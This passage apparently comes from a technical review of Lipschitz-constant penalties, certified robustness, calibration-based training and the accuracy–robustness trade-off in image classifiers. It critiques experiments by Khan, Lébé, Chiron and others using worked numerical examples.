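Khan and colleagues also contradict themselves about these datasets. They write in their results section that the penalised linear and SVM heads clearly outperform the unpenalised ones on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at small radii, but in their discussion they write that the improvement for these heads is confined to MNIST. They may mean only larger radii in the discussion, but they don't say so. They also describe clean accuracy as within one point of the baseline, but in their table the penalty lowers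 the linear model's clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on Imagenette.

Prototypes seem to matter more than the penalty. On the colour datasets, GLVQ on an unpenalised embedding withstands attacks better than the unpenalised linear and SVM heads. Adding the penalty clearly improves GLVQ under all three attacks only on MNIST. On Imagenette, the penalised GLVQ leads every other model under the one-step attack at radii above about 0.016, with 10.8% accuracy against 3.7% at the largest radius. Under PGD, however, the penalised SVM is the strongest model on Imagenette at the radii where accuracy is still substantial. The theorem gives no reason to expect the best head to differ between datasets.

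These comparisons rest on fairly weak attacks. PGD used a single random start and a preset step size, with 20 steps on the colour images and 40 on MNIST. Khan and colleagues leave AutoAttack to future work, though Croce and Hein proposed it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* as the minimal test for any new defence. AutoAttack's scale-independent loss would be useful here, because a penalty on output distances can alter the scale of the scores. The attacks also used cross-entropy for the linear and SVM heads but GLVQ's own loss for the prototypes, so part of the difference between the heads could come from the attacks.

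Their warning that the attacker should maximise only the classification loss applies to any method with a stability term, because the penalty has no role in choosing the label. Suppose that raising one pixel increases the classification loss at a rate of 0.2 but lowers the penalty at a rate of 0.5. The sum then has a slope of −0.3, so an attack that maximises it lowers the pixel and reduces the classification loss. In their preliminary runs, including the penalty in the attacked loss made the networks look much more robust than they were.

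### Why Imagenette lost the most accuracy

Three things may have contributed to Imagenette's 46-point loss. It has by far the fewest training images, its images have four times as many input values as CIFAR-10's, and the penalised network had not finished learning. With λ = 10, the network reached 65.1% validation accuracy after 50 epochs, compared with 74.7% without the penalty, a gap that Khan and colleagues attribute to slower convergence.

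The networks all trained for 50 epochs, but the number of parameter updates differed between datasets. Imagenette networks, trained on four fifths of the dataset in batches of 64, received about 5,900 updates, compared with about 15,600 for CIFAR-10 networks and 75,000 for MNIST networks. A heavily penalised Imagenette network might recover much of its accuracy with longer training. Isolating the effect of data size would require training on subsets of one dataset, at one resolution, with the same number of updates for each.

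The results for light penalties are also noisy. With λ = 1, the Imagenette network reached 76.36%, about 3 points above the unpenalised linear model's 73.20%. A weak penalty may have helped it generalise, but the unpenalised figure varies by 2.3 points between folds.

### How far away to sample

Khan and colleagues tested six values of σ from 0.03 to 0.5. On the colour datasets, a larger σ left a smaller penalty at the end of training, about ten times smaller at 0.5 than at 0.03. The penalty shrank because the allowed distance in the embedding grows in proportion to the input distance while the actual distance levels off, not because the network had become more stable.

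For example, suppose the embedding of a CIFAR-10 image never moves more than 0.5, however much noise is added. With σ = 0.03, the allowed distance is 0.053, and the embedding can move almost ten times that far. With σ = 0.5, neighbours are about 27.7 from the image and the allowed distance is 0.89, so no pair can violate the limit.

A penalty without a target does not allow a larger change in output for a more distant neighbour. For this reason, training with more noise lowered accuracy on noise-free images in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019). *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) also has no target and compares each image with a Gaussian copy at σ = 0.06. It applies the fitting loss only to the original images, because fitting labels on the noisy copies too led to underfitting. The hinge method also applies the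 fitting loss only to the original images.

Khan and colleagues recommend a σ of the same order as the largest attack radius. This makes sense for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, where σ = 0.03 puts neighbours at an ℓ2 distance of 1.66 from the input, close to the 1.74 between the centre of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and its corners. For an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the same σ would put neighbours more than three times the attack radius away, and σ = 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 would match the radius.

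Even with a well-matched σ, Gaussian neighbours in thousands of dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from the original point. If the network's output changes steeply close to the point but levels off well before that distance, the steep part adds little to the measured stretch ratio. Terjék draws the length of each perturbation at random, so the penalty applies at several scales.

### A tuning procedure

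Terjék suggests counting how many pairs violate the limit and keeping the number well away from both zero and the full batch. If too many do, he advises raising either the target or the weight. These changes have opposite effects on how strongly training restricts the network, so the count alone cannot settle which to make, and accuracy has to decide. The evidence supports the following order of work:

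1. Choose the norm and radius of the perturbations that matter. Set σ close to the radius for ℓ∞, or to the radius divided by √d for ℓ2, in the same units as the network's input. Varying the length of the perturbations guards against changes closer to the image.
2. Train a network without the penalty and record the stretch ratios of sampled pairs, the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack. A target above nearly all of these ratios will do nothing.
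3. Start with a target somewhat below the typical ratio and a small weight, then raise the weight in steps. If almost every pair still violates the limit, lowering L will change little and λ is the setting to adjust. If almost none does, raising λ will change little and L has to come down.
4. Train each candidate until its validation accuracy levels off, so that slow convergence does not pass for a cost of stability.
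5. Track the margin alongside the stretch ratio. If both fall by the same factor, the network has probably only rescaled its outputs.
6. Compare the candidates by clean accuracy and by AutoAttack accuracy at the chosen radius, leaving the penalty out of the attacked loss. Use held-out images for this choice and different ones for the final result. Khan and colleagues chose their settings on part of the training data that they later used for cross-validation, which may slightly flatter their results.
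7. Report L, λ and σ together, with the attained stretch and the violation rate. Where the network is small enough, add a certified upper bound on the local constant.

The search has to start again for each dataset. With L = 0.032 and λ = 10, the penalty left MNIST accuracy essentially unchanged but lowered Imagenette accuracy by 8 points.

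## Fixing the constant by constraint or by architecture

A penalty cannot guarantee its target, because training settles at a compromise between the penalty and the fitting loss. For example, suppose a single number s describes how steep a network is, the fitting loss is (s − 3)², and the target is s ≤ 1. With a hinge penalty, the total loss is

(s − 3)² + λ · max(0, s² − 1).

With λ = 1, this loss is lowest at s = 1.5, which is 50% steeper than the target of 1. Reaching the target requires λ to be at least 2, and for a real network nobody knows the required value before training.

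Nor does a penalty limit the slope in directions that training never sampled, or around test images.

### Letting the penalty weight adjust itself

Constrained training turns the target into a condition: minimise the fitting loss V subject to S ≤ L², where S is the squared stretch ratio and L is the target constant. The usual way to solve such a problem is a primal-dual method, which alternates between updating the network and updating a multiplier λ that acts as the penalty weight:

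1. Start with λ at zero or a small positive number.
2. Hold λ fixed and adjust the network's parameters to lower V + λ(S − L²).
3. Measure the violation, S − L². It is negative if the network is within the limit.
4. Add η times the violation to λ, where η is a small step size. If λ would become negative, set it to zero.
5. Repeat until λ and the violation settle.

In the example, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the first solution is s = 3. The violation is 8, so λ rises to 0.8. Then s falls to 1.67, the violation falls to 1.78, and λ rises to 0.98. The updates continue towards s = 1 and λ = 2, the smallest weight that meets the target.

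The final multiplier λ also measures how fast the fitting loss falls as the constraint is loosened. With λ = 2, loosening the limit from s² ≤ 1 to s² ≤ 1.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. If λ ends at zero, the constraint has not raised the fitting loss.

*Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* (Cerviño et al., 2022) shows that, under typical conditions, learning a function with a limited Lipschitz constant on a manifold is equivalent to manifold regularisation with weights that adapt during training. These weights can differ between points, which helps with the spikes described earlier that barely affect an average penalty. The weight at one point can keep rising until the function is no longer too steep there, without penalising other points more heavily.

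A neural network's loss is not convex, so the updates may oscillate or settle at a poor solution. Even when they converge, the constraint holds only for the pairs sampled during training. A strict limit can also reduce accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep, raising the weight to 100 lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and still left the mean stretch ratio just above the target. A multiplier would have had to rise further to enforce the target on average.

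### A ceiling and a floor

Melo, Santiago and Lu (2026), in *Learning to Emulate Chaos*, propose a two-sided hinge that penalises a network for being too steep or too flat:

h(U − L_max) + h(L_min − D).

Here h is a smooth version of max(0, ·). U is the product of the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices, an upper bound on the stability constant. D is the mean spectral norm of the Jacobian over a few inputs from the current batch.

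This is still a penalty, so U may end up above L_max. But U is a proved upper bound rather than a sampled ratio, so its final value is guaranteed for every input, even if it exceeds L_max.

The lower bound is needed because a constant function satisfies any upper bound on the stability constant. A classifier's fitting loss usually prevents it from becoming constant, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiments even with a target of zero. Melo and colleagues' network has no labels to fit. It reduces the state of a chaotic system to a few summary statistics, and a second network, the emulator, learns to produce simulations whose statistics match those of the real system. If the summary network is constant, the statistics match however poor the simulation is.

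Training the summary network to make the mismatch as large as possible should discourage flatness, but one version collapsed anyway. Its median Jacobian norm on validation data was 0.000, although the maximum was 5.762. The floor uses a mean because the maximum would have hidden the collapse. Stopping the summary network's training early kept every norm between 0.25 and 0.72.

The experiments with the two-sided hinge used a different version, which had not collapsed, on a 60-variable model of the atmosphere:

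| Ceiling | Upper bound U | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 1.52 |
| None | 8.69 | 1.61 |

The floor was 0.01, far below all of these Jacobian norms, so the results provide little evidence about whether it works. It was probably also too low to catch the collapse in the other version. In that version, 5% of the norms were at least 0.394, so the mean was at least 0.0197, about twice the floor.

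Melo and colleagues report that the hinge preserved or slightly improved the emulator. On noisy data, however, the error in the distribution of the statistics rose from 0.151 to 0.176 with a ceiling of 4, while on clean data it fell from 0.115 to 0.090. Training took about four times as much computation because the Jacobian had to be computed at every step, and they recommend the hinge only where the constant must be controlled explicitly.

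### Bounding every layer

A network's architecture can guarantee a limit on the stability constant throughout training. A layer with weight matrix W stretches distances by at most a factor of the spectral norm of W, and a ReLU never increases a distance. The network's stability constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. This bound holds for every pair of inputs, including test images.

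Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm whenever the network runs. Every layer, and therefore the whole network, then has a constant of at most 1, whatever training does to the underlying weights. Multiplying the final scores by L gives a network with a constant of at most L.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is often much larger than the true constant. For example, a two-layer network might have one input x, two hidden units, ReLU(3x) and ReLU(−3x), and an output equal to twice their sum. The spectral norms are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √8 ≈ 2.83, so their product is 12. But the output is 6|x|, whose constant is 6. The product is twice the true constant because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens for x ≠ 0.

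The product of norms can also overstate the constant because layers can stretch different directions. For the earlier pair of layers that together leave the input unchanged, the product is 100, but the true constant is 1. These errors multiply with depth, so if each pair of layers makes the bound twice as large as necessary, the bound for 30 layers is about 33,000 times too large.

With bounded layers, this looseness makes the network flatter than the limit requires. If a layer has a spectral norm of 1 but halves the signal in some direction, 16 such layers can shrink that signal by a factor of 65,536. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, avoid most of this loss by keeping all the singular values of each layer, the factors by which it stretches its main directions, close to 1. After scaling a matrix M to have spectral norm 1, they repeatedly replace it with

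1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM.

Each iteration changes every singular value s of the weight matrix to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Four iterations take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999, while a value of 1 doesn't change. Replacing ReLU with GroupSort also keeps the activation from shrinking the signal, because GroupSort sorts values within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero.

### From a constant to a certified radius

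A proved upper bound L on the constant certifies the ℓ2 radius given earlier. The formula for that radius contains a factor of √2 because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the norm of the change in the score vector. Let m be the margin of a correctly classified input, and let Δ be the change in the score vector when the input moves by a distance r. Then ‖Δ‖ ≤ Lr.

The gap between the correct class y and another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, this change is largest when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount, ‖Δ‖/√2 each. The gap can therefore shrink by at most √2 · Lr, and the label stays correct as long as

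r < m / (√2 · L).

With m = 3 and L = 10, the certified radius is 0.21. The earlier condition that the margin exceed 2Lε gives only 0.15, because it allows both scores to change by the full Lε at once.

An ℓ2 certificate is weak against ℓ∞ perturbations. A common test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255 ≈ 0.141 in ℓ2. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside this ℓ2 ball has a radius of 0.141/√3,072 ≈ 0.0025, which is less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel value.

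### Moving along the trade-off with loss temperature

With a fixed constant, the loss function still affects the balance between accuracy and robustness. Lébé and colleagues use the loss

(1/τ) · CE(τ f(x), y),

where CE is cross-entropy and τ is the temperature. Some papers divide the scores by the temperature instead, which reverses its effect.

For two classes, this loss pushes an example's margin m upwards with strength 1/(1 + exp(τm)). At τ = 1, the strength is 0.38 for a correctly classified example with margin 0.5 and 0.52 for a misclassified one with margin −0.1, so training enlarges the good margin almost as strongly as it corrects the mistake. At τ = 32, the strengths are about 0.0000001 and 0.96, so training almost exclusively corrects the mistake. Raising the temperature τ therefore favours accuracy over wide margins.

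Lébé and colleagues apply these ideas to object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as classify them. They compare a standard detector (SSD) with two constrained versions. LipSSD has the stricter limit, and SLipSSD rescales its layers so that the constant can be larger. The table gives mean average precision in percent, counting a predicted box as a match if it overlaps the true box enough. One attack targets the class labels and the other targets the box positions.

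| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |

On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, the stricter detector loses 22 points on clean images. Some of this loss may come from starting with untrained weights, since the constrained layers cannot use standard pretrained ones. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three kinds of object, it loses only 3 points. The attack on KITTI is also much weaker. Its radius is a third as large, and KITTI images have about 12 times as many pixel values, so the average change per value is about a tenth of that on Pascal VOC.

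Lébé and colleagues trained SLipSSD at several temperatures on Pascal VOC. Lower temperatures reduced clean precision but increased precision under attack. The same trade-off appeared under the box attack, although the temperature affects only the classification loss. They suggest that the temperature changes the features that both parts of the detector share.

Bounded layers were less effective than adversarial training in these tests. Under the class attack at a radius of 5, an adversarially trained SSD had 16.8% precision, down from 64.1% on clean images, while SLipSSD had 2.7%, down from 65.1%. Compared with adversarial training alone, combining the two methods lowered precision under the class attack to 13.2%, but raised it from 38.4% to 53.7% under an attack that changes object labels and was not used in training. None of the detectors has a certificate, because the part that predicts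 box positions has no limit on its constant. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD, but no longer to run.

### Choosing the constant by calibration

The effect of temperature is easier to measure in image classifiers. Multiplying the scores by τ inside the loss is equivalent to training a network with a constant τ times as large. Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the constant. They measured AutoAttack accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and certified accuracy, calculated from the certified radius, at a radius of 0.141. The last two rows come from their training method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), which selects the limit automatically.

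| Limit on the constant | Clean | AutoAttack (0.5) | Certified (0.141) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% | 23.02% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% | 13.46% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% | 3.21% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% | 1.60% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% | 5.51% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% | 0.79% |
| LiST with offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% | 1.17% |

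As the limit on the constant rises from 4 to 128, clean accuracy increases and robustness falls. But the network with a limit of 1 is worse than the one with a limit of 4 on every measure, so beyond some point a tighter limit no longer improves even robustness.

Certified accuracy falls faster than AutoAttack accuracy as the limit on the constant rises. Certifying a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of about 0.2 times the constant, which is 0.8 for a limit of 4 and 25.6 for a limit of 128. Training with cross-entropy does little to produce margins as large as 25.6, because the gradient of the loss is already below 0.0001 at a margin of 10. The network with a limit of 128 is therefore probably robust at this radius on many more inputs than the 0.77% that can be certified.

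LiST selects the limit by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between these two percentages. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by a number T after training. An overconfident network needs T above 1, and an underconfident one needs T below 1. LiST uses T to adjust the constant during training:

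1. Train for one epoch on 90% of the training data with the current limit L.
2. Find the best T on the other 10%.
3. Replace L with L/T. For example, if L = 40 and T = 1.1, the new limit is 36.4.
4. Repeat until L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs.
5. Fix L and train for another 100 epochs on all the data.

The method reached final limits within 3% of one another from starting values between 0.01 and 10, and in the main experiment L settled at about 34.7. Rescaling a trained network's scores can't replace training with a larger limit. Multiplying the scores of a network trained with a limit of 1 by about 1.85 would calibrate it, but its labels would not change, so its accuracy would remain 63.14%. Training with a limit of 32 gives good calibration and 86.73% accuracy.

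LiST replaces a search over many limits with one longer run, but it does not greatly improve the trade-off. Its results are close to those for a fixed limit of 32. To get a more robust network, Chiron and colleagues subtract an offset from the correct class's score in the loss, so training must produce a larger margin. With an offset of 3, accuracy and robustness are close to those for a fixed limit of 4, with much better calibration. The user still has to choose the offset, because calibration does not determine how much robustness an application needs.

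The last step, training on all the data, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.87% to 86.89%. The certified figure for LiST is uncertain because Chiron and colleagues report 34.52% in their main results but 25.78% in another table for what appears to be the same setting. The gap is about five times the variation they report between runs.

Adversarial training again does better against attacks. Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 has almost the same clean accuracy as LiST, at 86.99%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 61.88%, compared with 43.29% for LiST. But LiST offers a certificate for some inputs and more reliable probabilities.

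### Transformers with enforced constants

Lébé and colleagues left transformers out of their study because they consider limiting the constant of self-attention an open problem. Self-attention, which combines information from different parts of a transformer's input, multiplies quantities that all depend on that input. Its slope can therefore grow with the size of the input, as the slope of x² does, so no finite constant holds for all inputs. Bounding the slope requires limiting both the weights and the size of the values that enter each attention layer.

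Newhouse and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, trained transformers with such bounds enforced throughout. To match an ordinary transformer's accuracy on internet text, they had to let the upper bound grow to more than 200 digits. With a bound that large, a margin of 10 would certify a radius smaller than 10⁻¹⁹⁸, which is too small to be useful. The true constant may be far smaller, because errors in the bound multiply from layer to layer.

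### Checking the constant after training

Instead of enforcing a bound, one can train the network by any method and then measure its constant. Sampling, the spectral norm of the Jacobian at a single point, and a successful attack all give lower bounds. If an attack moves an input with margin m by a distance r and changes its label, the score vector must have changed by at least m/√2, so the constant is at least m/(√2 · r).

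For example, if the margin is 3 and an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.5, the constant within that radius is at least 4.2. If a proof also shows that the constant there is at most 10, the certified radius is 0.21. The nearest label change is then at a distance between 0.21 and 0.5 from the input.

Proved upper bounds become much tighter when they cover only a small region. The method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* works through the network one layer at a time:

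1. Bound how fast each unit's value z can change with the input.
2. Multiply this rate by the radius of the region to find the range of z. For example, if z = 0.8 at the centre and changes at a rate of at most 2, a radius of 0.3 gives a range from 0.2 to 1.4.
3. Use the range to limit the unit's slope. A ReLU with this range is always on, so its slope is exactly 1. With a radius of 0.5, z could be negative, so the slope could be 0 or 1.
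4. Use these slope limits to compute a bound for the next layer. The more accurate versions of the method solve a small optimisation problem at this step, and the fastest uses a formula.

A local bound can be far smaller than the product of spectral norms. For a randomly generated network with 30 steps, each the size of a 128-unit hidden layer, that product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian norm at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the upper bounds from the two more accurate versions of the local method fell to about the Jacobian norm. Since that norm is a lower bound, the two bounds together determine the true constant almost exactly over the smallest regions. Over large regions, the local method has little advantage over a global bound.

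*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% clean accuracy. Only one was trained with Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty. At every ℓ2 radius from 1/256 to 1/2, that network had a smaller average proved upper bound on the stability constant and a lower failure rate under PGD. The bounds cover only 20 inputs, but they are evidence that the penalty reduced the constant in all directions around those inputs, including directions that training never sampled.

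The penalised network's product of spectral norms was 236.4, which would certify a radius of only 0.024 at a margin of 8. Local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger without any change to the network. A local bound cannot certify a radius larger than the region it covers, so if the formula gives 0.3 from a bound valid within 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25. A verifier can try several regions and keep the largest radius that any of them certifies.

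The method handles only plain feedforward networks, and extending it to convolutional and residual networks, including the ResNet-18s used on CIFAR-10, remains future work.

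## Why a smaller constant can cost accuracy

A limit on the stability constant restricts regression and classification in different ways. A regressor has to output particular numbers, so if two nearby inputs have very different targets, a function that changes slowly cannot match both. A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, which it can do with scores that barely differ.

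### Regression: close inputs with different targets

Suppose that two inputs x and x′ are τ apart, their targets y and y′ are Δ apart, and f has a stability constant of at most L. The outputs f(x) and f(x′) are then at most Lτ apart. One way to get from y to y′ is to go from y to f(x), then to f(x′), then to y′. By the triangle inequality, this route is at least as long as the direct distance:

Δ ≤ |y − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − y′| ≤ (error at x) + Lτ + (error at x′).

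The two errors therefore add up to at least Δ − Lτ, so f has an error of at least

(Δ − Lτ)/2

on one of the two inputs. With Δ = 1, τ = 0.1 and L = 2, the outputs can differ by only 0.2, and one error is at least 0.4. If the targets are 0 and 1, outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 achieve this minimum. Fitting both targets exactly requires L to be at least 10.

When each target is a single number, such pairs are the only obstacle to fitting a training set. Let e be the largest value of (Δ − Lτ)/2 over all pairs of examples, or zero if every value is negative. The function

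f(x) = the smallest value of yⱼ + e + L‖x − xⱼ‖ over all examples j

has a constant of at most L everywhere and comes within e of every target. A limit on the constant therefore costs nothing on the training data if it is at least as large as the steepest slope between any two examples.

*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) proves the same trade-off in the other direction. If a regressor comes within η of two targets that are Δ apart, at inputs less than τ apart, its local stability constant is at least (Δ − 2η)/τ. In the example above, errors of 0.1 would require a constant of at least 8. The bound holds at every point in a small ball around x, not just at x. If two examples have identical inputs but targets Δ apart, at least one error is Δ/2 or more, however large the constant.

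They illustrate the trade-off with the function sin(1 + 0.9r), where r is the distance from the centre of a square. Its slope never exceeds 0.9. They added noise of up to 0.01 to each coordinate and up to 0.03 to each target, and trained two kinds of regressor on 90 points. They tuned each kind once to reproduce the noisy targets almost exactly and once to fit them more loosely. The errors below are root-mean-square, and the constants are lower bounds estimated from the test points.

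| Regressor | Training error | Test error | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, close fit | 0.0003 | 0.1507 | 2.11 |
| Gaussian process, loose fit | 0.0146 | 0.0169 | 0.93 |
| Support vector regression, close fit | 0.0002 | 0.3098 | 3.89 |
| Support vector regression, loose fit | 0.0134 | 0.0162 | 0.92 |

The more stable regressors have higher training errors but much lower test errors. In this case, stability reduces only their ability to fit noise.

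The lower bound probably does not explain why the close fits are so steep. Gottschling and colleagues get a value of about 2.1 from it with τ = 0.014, Δ = 0.03 and the average training error as η. But the bound applies only if two inputs are as close as τ. If the 900 points form an even 30 by 30 grid, neighbours are about 0.07 apart, and the noise cannot bring them closer than 0.059. The slope between any two examples is then at most about 1.6, so a function with that constant could fit every target exactly.

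The close fits are therefore steeper than the data require. They are also so inaccurate that always guessing 0.9 would give a lower test error than either of them, since almost all the targets lie between 0.76 and 1.03. The experiment shows how overfitting affects these two methods, but is weaker evidence about the bound itself.

### Classification: the margin shrinks with the constant

Dividing all of a classifier's scores by ten divides its stability constant and its margins by ten but changes no label, so a smaller constant need not reduce accuracy. This doesn't work for a regressor, because its scaled outputs would miss their targets.

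For classification, the regression bound becomes a bound on margins. Suppose the sign of a classifier's single score gives the label, and two inputs of opposite classes are τ apart. If the classifier labels both correctly, the sizes of the two scores add up to at most Lτ. With τ = 0.1 and L = 2, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 are possible, so the classifier can still label both inputs correctly. Dividing the size of each score by L gives its certified radius. The two radii add up to at most τ whatever the value of L, so the distance between the classes limits robustness here.

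*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) states that when two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier with zero training error must have a large constant near them. This is true if the outputs have to differ by a fixed amount, as when a network returns labels coded as 0 and 1, but not if it returns scores, which can be arbitrarily small as long as their order is right.

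In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) apply the rescaling argument to networks whose constant is at most 1 everywhere. Any ordinary network g has a finite constant L, and g/L has a constant of at most 1 and gives the same labels. Limiting the constant to 1 therefore does not rule out any decision boundary. To demonstrate this, they assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and trained a network with a constant of at most 1 until it fitted 99.96% of the labels.

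### Why the loss can be responsible

Networks with a limited constant nevertheless tend to be less accurate in practice, and Béthune and colleagues attribute part of this to the loss. For two classes with labels y = ±1, cross-entropy with temperature t is

log(1 + exp(−t · y · f(x))).

This loss keeps falling as the margin of a correctly classified example grows. An ordinary network can increase all its margins at once by scaling up its scores. Limiting the stability constant prevents this, so the network may instead get a few examples wrong to increase the margins of many others.

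For example, suppose twenty inputs lie on a line: nine positive ones at 0, one negative at 1, one positive at 2 and nine negative ones at 3. The slope of f can be at most 1. The straight line f(x) = 1.5 − x gets the two isolated examples wrong but gives the other eighteen a margin of 1.5. A zigzag with values 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 at the four positions gets all twenty right with margins of 0.5.

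| | Straight line | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Total loss at t = 1 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Total loss at t = 10 | 10.0 | 0.13 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.4 | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 1 | 90% | 0% |

At t = 1, every function that satisfies the slope limit and labels all twenty inputs correctly has a total loss above 7.0, so training would produce a less accurate function, such as the straight line. At t = 10, the zigzag is far better, although only the loss has changed and the limit on the constant is the same. Béthune and colleagues show the same effect with two classes, each made up of a large cluster (weight 0.9) and a small one (weight 0.1). At low temperatures, the trained function treats the small clusters as noise.

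In one study, a small convolutional network with a constant of at most 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the researchers tuned the loss. The network had no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout, all of which usually help. Software libraries set the loss's temperature to 1 by default, and the researchers think this partly explains the low accuracy in earlier work.

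Tuning the loss does not remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because raising the temperature makes the network more accurate but narrows its margins. In the example, the zigzag is more robust than the straight line at a radius of 0.4 but has no robust accuracy at a radius of 1. No classifier could get all twenty inputs right and remain correct within a radius of 1, because inputs of opposite classes are only 1 apart.

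Béthune and colleagues describe the two ends of this range. One end is the signed distance function, whose score is the distance from the input to the boundary of the most accurate classifier, with the sign indicating the class. No equally accurate classifier has larger certified radii. The other end is the function with the largest average certified radius, where the radius counts as negative for misclassified inputs. Cross-entropy training approaches this function as the temperature falls towards zero. The function's error rate can be close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap. The straight line in the example is a function of this kind.

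Some of the accuracy that networks lose as the weight of a stability penalty rises may come from how the penalty interacts with cross-entropy. The penalty grows as scores become steeper, while cross-entropy keeps falling as margins widen, and the combined loss may be lowest when the network fits unusual examples poorly. An experiment that varies the penalty weight but always uses the same fitting loss cannot separate this effect from a real conflict between stability and accuracy.

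### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict on real data

In the example, a classifier can be both fully accurate and robust at a radius of 0.4, but not at a radius of 1. The dispute about image classifiers is largely about which of these cases real images resemble.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Each input has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 900 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, and changing it by 0.2 does not reverse its sign. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.033, so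 its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label moves the mean of this average to the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid this. After the attack, an ordinary positive example is identical to one of the rare negative examples whose strong feature is misleading, so a classifier cannot classify both correctly. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of the rare examples, because they make up 5% of the total. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the attacked ordinary examples correctly, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

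Yang and colleagues argue that image classes are different because they are well separated. They measured distances in four image datasets and found that images of different classes were at least 2r apart, with r much larger than the radius that attacks normally use. They then prove that separation of this kind allows a classifier to be accurate and robust at once. For two classes, a suitable score is

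f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative input − distance to the nearest positive input) / 2r.

At a positive input, the distance to the nearest positive input is zero and the distance to the nearest negative one is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. A step changes each distance by at most the step's length, so the constant of f is at most 1/r. A step shorter than r therefore changes f by less than 1 and cannot reverse its sign.

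The proof is sound, so the argument depends on whether the classes are separated. Distances that Gottschling and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. For 95% of the 40,000 training images they used, the nearest other image is at an ℓ2 distance of at least 27.4 in standardised pixel values, or about 6.9 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. (They applied a wavelet transform first, but it leaves ℓ2 distances unchanged.) Two images that far apart must differ by at least 6.9/√3,072 ≈ 0.12 in some pixel value, so their ℓ∞ neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 ≈ 0.031 do not overlap. These figures don't cover the closest 5% of images, which could include pairs with different labels.

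However, classes that are separated in a sample may still overlap in the population it comes from. In the task with weak features, the noise is normally distributed, so any combination of weak features could belong to either class, and the classes overlap completely. Yet the probability that two inputs of opposite classes differ by 2 or less in every one of the 900 weak features is below 10⁻⁶⁰. A sample of 50,000 inputs would therefore show a separation of r = 1 or more, five times the attack radius of 0.2, although no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust.

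The measurements on images are therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute. Human vision is better evidence that a suitable classifier exists, because people can usually still name the object in a photograph after a perturbation of 8/255. The perturbed image must therefore still contain the information they rely on.

### Existence and what training finds

Even if an accurate and stable classifier exists, training may not find it. As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets. These networks show that the architecture can represent such a function, but not that training on a normal training set will find it.

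Their distance-based score has the same limitation. It uses the distance to every possible input of each class. If only the training images are available, its sign gives each new image the label of the nearest training image. That rule is stable around every training image but classifies new photographs poorly, because distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph contains.

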